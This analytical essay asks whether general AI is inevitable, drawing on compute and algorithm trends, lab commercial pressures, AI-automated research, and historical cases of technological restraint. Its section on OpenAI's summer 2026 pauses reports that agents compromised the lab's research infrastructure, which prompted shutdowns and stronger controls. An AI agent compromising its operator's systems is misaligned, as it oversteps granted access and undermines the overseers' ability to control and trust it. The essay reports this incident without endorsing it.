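Even on a fixed budget, AI labs could buy more computing power each year because hardware is improving. Labs have roughly tripled their spending on training every year, but computing power per dollar has also risen by about 37% a year, doubling in a little over two years. Some of that improvement would continue without AI products, because phones, games and scientific computing also need better chips. But AI labs and cloud companies are now the main customers for the most advanced chips, so hardware would probably improve more slowly without their demand.

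Better algorithms have contributed more than better hardware. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues compared more than 200 results from language models built between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. Their uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

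Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of model capabilities has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. But the index cannot show how much of the speedup came from better algorithms and how much from the extra compute that labs put into reinforcement learning.

The table estimates what would happen to effective compute, which counts both chips and algorithms, if spending stopped growing.

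| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time needed for five years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps tripling | 11.5-fold | 5 years |
| Spending stays flat, and algorithms improve as fast as before | 3.8-fold | 9 years |
| Spending stays flat, and algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 1.7-fold | about 23 years |

Whether general AI takes 9 years or 23 in this example depends on how heavily algorithmic progress relies on more compute. It could rely on compute because researchers need chips to test their ideas, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. That model supports the last row of the table.

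Hans Gundlach and colleagues found another reason in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier estimates implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models one at a time, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing older recurrent networks with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

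Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one in a small training run and 50 times as efficient in a very large one. A lab that never gets enough chips for the large run gains only a factor of two, even if it knows how the design works. If much of the apparent progress in algorithms is like this, it would have helped little had labs not also been buying more chips.

The last row is still probably too pessimistic for the first few years, because labs on a flat budget would keep adding new chips to those they already had and would have many untested ideas. The table also assumes that people do all the research. But it shows that the inevitability claim leaves out timing. Research might well reach general AI without further growth in spending, yet take many years longer to do so.

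### What the leaders of labs say about commercial pressure

Hassabis told the Guardian in 2025 that, if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer while researchers did more work like AlphaFold. It is not obvious that this order of work would have delayed general AI, since scientists funded by Alphabet might have built it quietly. But without products, they would have had less money and learned less from people using their models.

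After ChatGPT's release, Google had DeepMind make products. In August 2026 Alphabet reorganised its AI division, Hassabis left his main management role, and several leaders of the Gemini project left the company. Infobae, citing Reuters, also reported that the main version of the latest Gemini had missed its planned June release, which worried investors. It did not say that the delay caused the reorganisation. DeepMind, which once had no customers and lost hundreds of millions of pounds a year, now had investors watching its release dates.

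Anthropic tried to resist the pressure before the boom began. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It did not want to speed up the development of AI capabilities and was wary of showing the public what the most advanced models could do.

OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off the boom anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4, and said the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed by then. Anthropic gave up its chance to be first with consumers but kept its place in the field, and by 2026 it was earning billions of dollars from businesses.

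If an early Claude would have started the same boom six months before ChatGPT, the formula for an earlier wake-up implies that holding it back delayed general AI by roughly three months if research inputs were doubling every year before the boom, or roughly five weeks if they were tripling. But Anthropic was little known in 2022, and its first chatbot might have impressed specialists without starting a boom. The episode is much better evidence that other labs can make up for one lab's restraint than it is of what would have happened if OpenAI and Google had held back as well.

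By September 2026, the leaders of several labs were asking for a slower pace while still competing. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown by companies and mandatory safety rules. Dario Amodei asked for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Donald Trump dismissed the risks as "a hoax", and that Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang thought companies could safely set the pace themselves.

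Anthropic's share filing shows why the calls had little immediate effect. thezvi reads it as committing the company to slow down only if the whole industry does, and as basing its business plan on AI that improves AI. In the filing, Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not develop such AI. Companies must list such risks for investors, but Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, also argued that competition makes it harder to put safety first.

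### AI that works for its own makers

A lab can also build models for its own use. A model that helps the lab's researchers write code and run experiments is worth building even if nobody outside the lab will pay for it. The lab then has less need to ask what consumers or businesses want, and can train the model for AI research first. Discovery Loop, for example, plans to use its systems on its own work before offering them to anyone else.

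The large labs already use their models this way. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without human help, sorting the tasks by how long they would take a person. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives these figures:

| Research tasks given to OpenAI's agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
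| Tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) relays a warning that some of the improvement since March may come from a change in what researchers hand over to agents. It also reports that the pre-training researchers for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described working out ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

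Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" work when it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully on its own in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as staff messages, so the figure depends on how it classified the work.

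Neither percentage measures how much faster general AI is arriving. If agents did 26% of a lab's work instantly and without human help, people would still need 74% of the old time for the rest, so the lab would get through its work about 1.35 times as fast. AI progress would speed up by less than that, because researchers would still have to wait for chips to run experiments.

Researchers disagree about how much AI progress speeds up when the people working on it become more productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions whether Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive using its model Mythos. Anthropic thought productivity would have to rise roughly ten times further, to about fortyfold, to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood guesses that people working five times as fast would be enough. If progress rises as a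 fixed power of people's speed, a real fourfold increase would make AI progress about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's.

The disagreement is largely about whether more research labour can replace compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from four leading labs. Labour seemed able to replace compute fairly easily when they counted each lab's total research compute, but hardly at all when they assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models. With so few labs, the data cannot show which version is right.

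Automated research also uses a lot of compute. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at customer prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep the best agents for three months. The researchers valued the agents highly, since permanently losing 30% of research compute sets a lab back by about three months when that compute grows fourfold a year. But the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that compute may limit progress more as agents remove other obstacles.

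A lab with an automated researcher could therefore ignore what customers want from a chatbot before it could do without their money, because it would still need somebody to pay for the chips. It could do without sales for as long as investors believed that the research would soon produce something far more valuable. The Decoder describes a scenario, set out by Anthropic, in which AI systems improve themselves fully and compute is the only limit on their pace. In that scenario, money for chips would matter more than it does now.

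### Inevitability as a sales story

The AI Now Institute argues that AI companies promote the idea that general AI is inevitable because it helps them raise money. Investors have a reason to keep paying for data centres if general AI always seems close. The belief that another company will build it anyway also gives governments an excuse to leave the industry alone. The institute adds that people who warn of catastrophe can have the same effect, since they too describe AI as enormously powerful.

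SSI fits this account fairly well, because it raised billions of dollars on a promise, and so do the neolabs as a group. Their funding shows that research can continue without sales, but only while investors believe in the result. That belief is partly self-fulfilling, because investors who hold it pay for the research. They could also lose it, as funders of expert systems did in the late 1980s, and the lost funding would make the result less likely.

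The institute's doubts about the technology have held up less well than its account of the money. It cited a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general AI. Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning, so those researchers may have been right about scaling alone. The institute also repeated the view that large models can only rearrange what people have already created, but the models' mathematical discoveries contradict this. Companies can exaggerate to sell shares and still be right about the direction of research.

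### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argued in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that people can slow a valuable technology. She listed technologies that people have slowed or avoided despite their apparent value, including nuclear power, genetically modified crops, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. AI Impacts has since collected more cases under the name "resisted technological temptations". Grace argued that researchers, companies and governments respond to norms, laws and fear as well as to profit, so a strong incentive to build something does not guarantee that anyone will.

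The restraint lasted for very different lengths of time. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. After a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, most of the work resumed under safety rules, and within a few years a company was making human insulin from modified bacteria. The taboo on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries then banned human cloning, and nobody has credibly reported cloning a person.

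Demand explains part of the difference. Diabetics needed insulin, while very few people wanted a cloned child. Demand doesn't explain nuclear power as well, because people wanted electricity and many countries still stopped building reactors. They stopped partly because of high costs and strict rules, and coal and gas could generate electricity instead. On this evidence, restraint lasts longest when few people want the product or when they have a good substitute. Narrow tools might be a good substitute for general AI.

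General AI makes restraint harder in some ways. A lab that holds back may lose everything to a rival, and software is easier to copy than a reactor. But training the largest models requires huge numbers of chips from a few manufacturers, so governments could monitor training by counting chips.

### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI held back some of its research in July and August 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Much of the training it then allowed on its Astra models was used to test new safety measures. OpenAI says some research resumed under stronger controls while other work stayed on hold.

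On August 7 the company found early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and moved work on the model to more secure systems. Over the following week, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed compute to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%. This implies that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

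The pauses disprove the strongest version of the inevitability claim, since a leading lab stopped profitable work on its best models and its business survived. But they did little to change when general AI will arrive. Based on the earlier estimate of OpenAI's share of the leading labs' compute, stopping all of its research for two weeks would have delayed the field by about four days. The true delay was probably much shorter, because OpenAI's researchers moved to other models and its rivals kept working.

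A longer delay would need an agreement that covers all the leading labs and specifies how they may use the freed chips. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 that labs agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase. Such limits would apply to research as well as products, so they would bind SSI as much as OpenAI.
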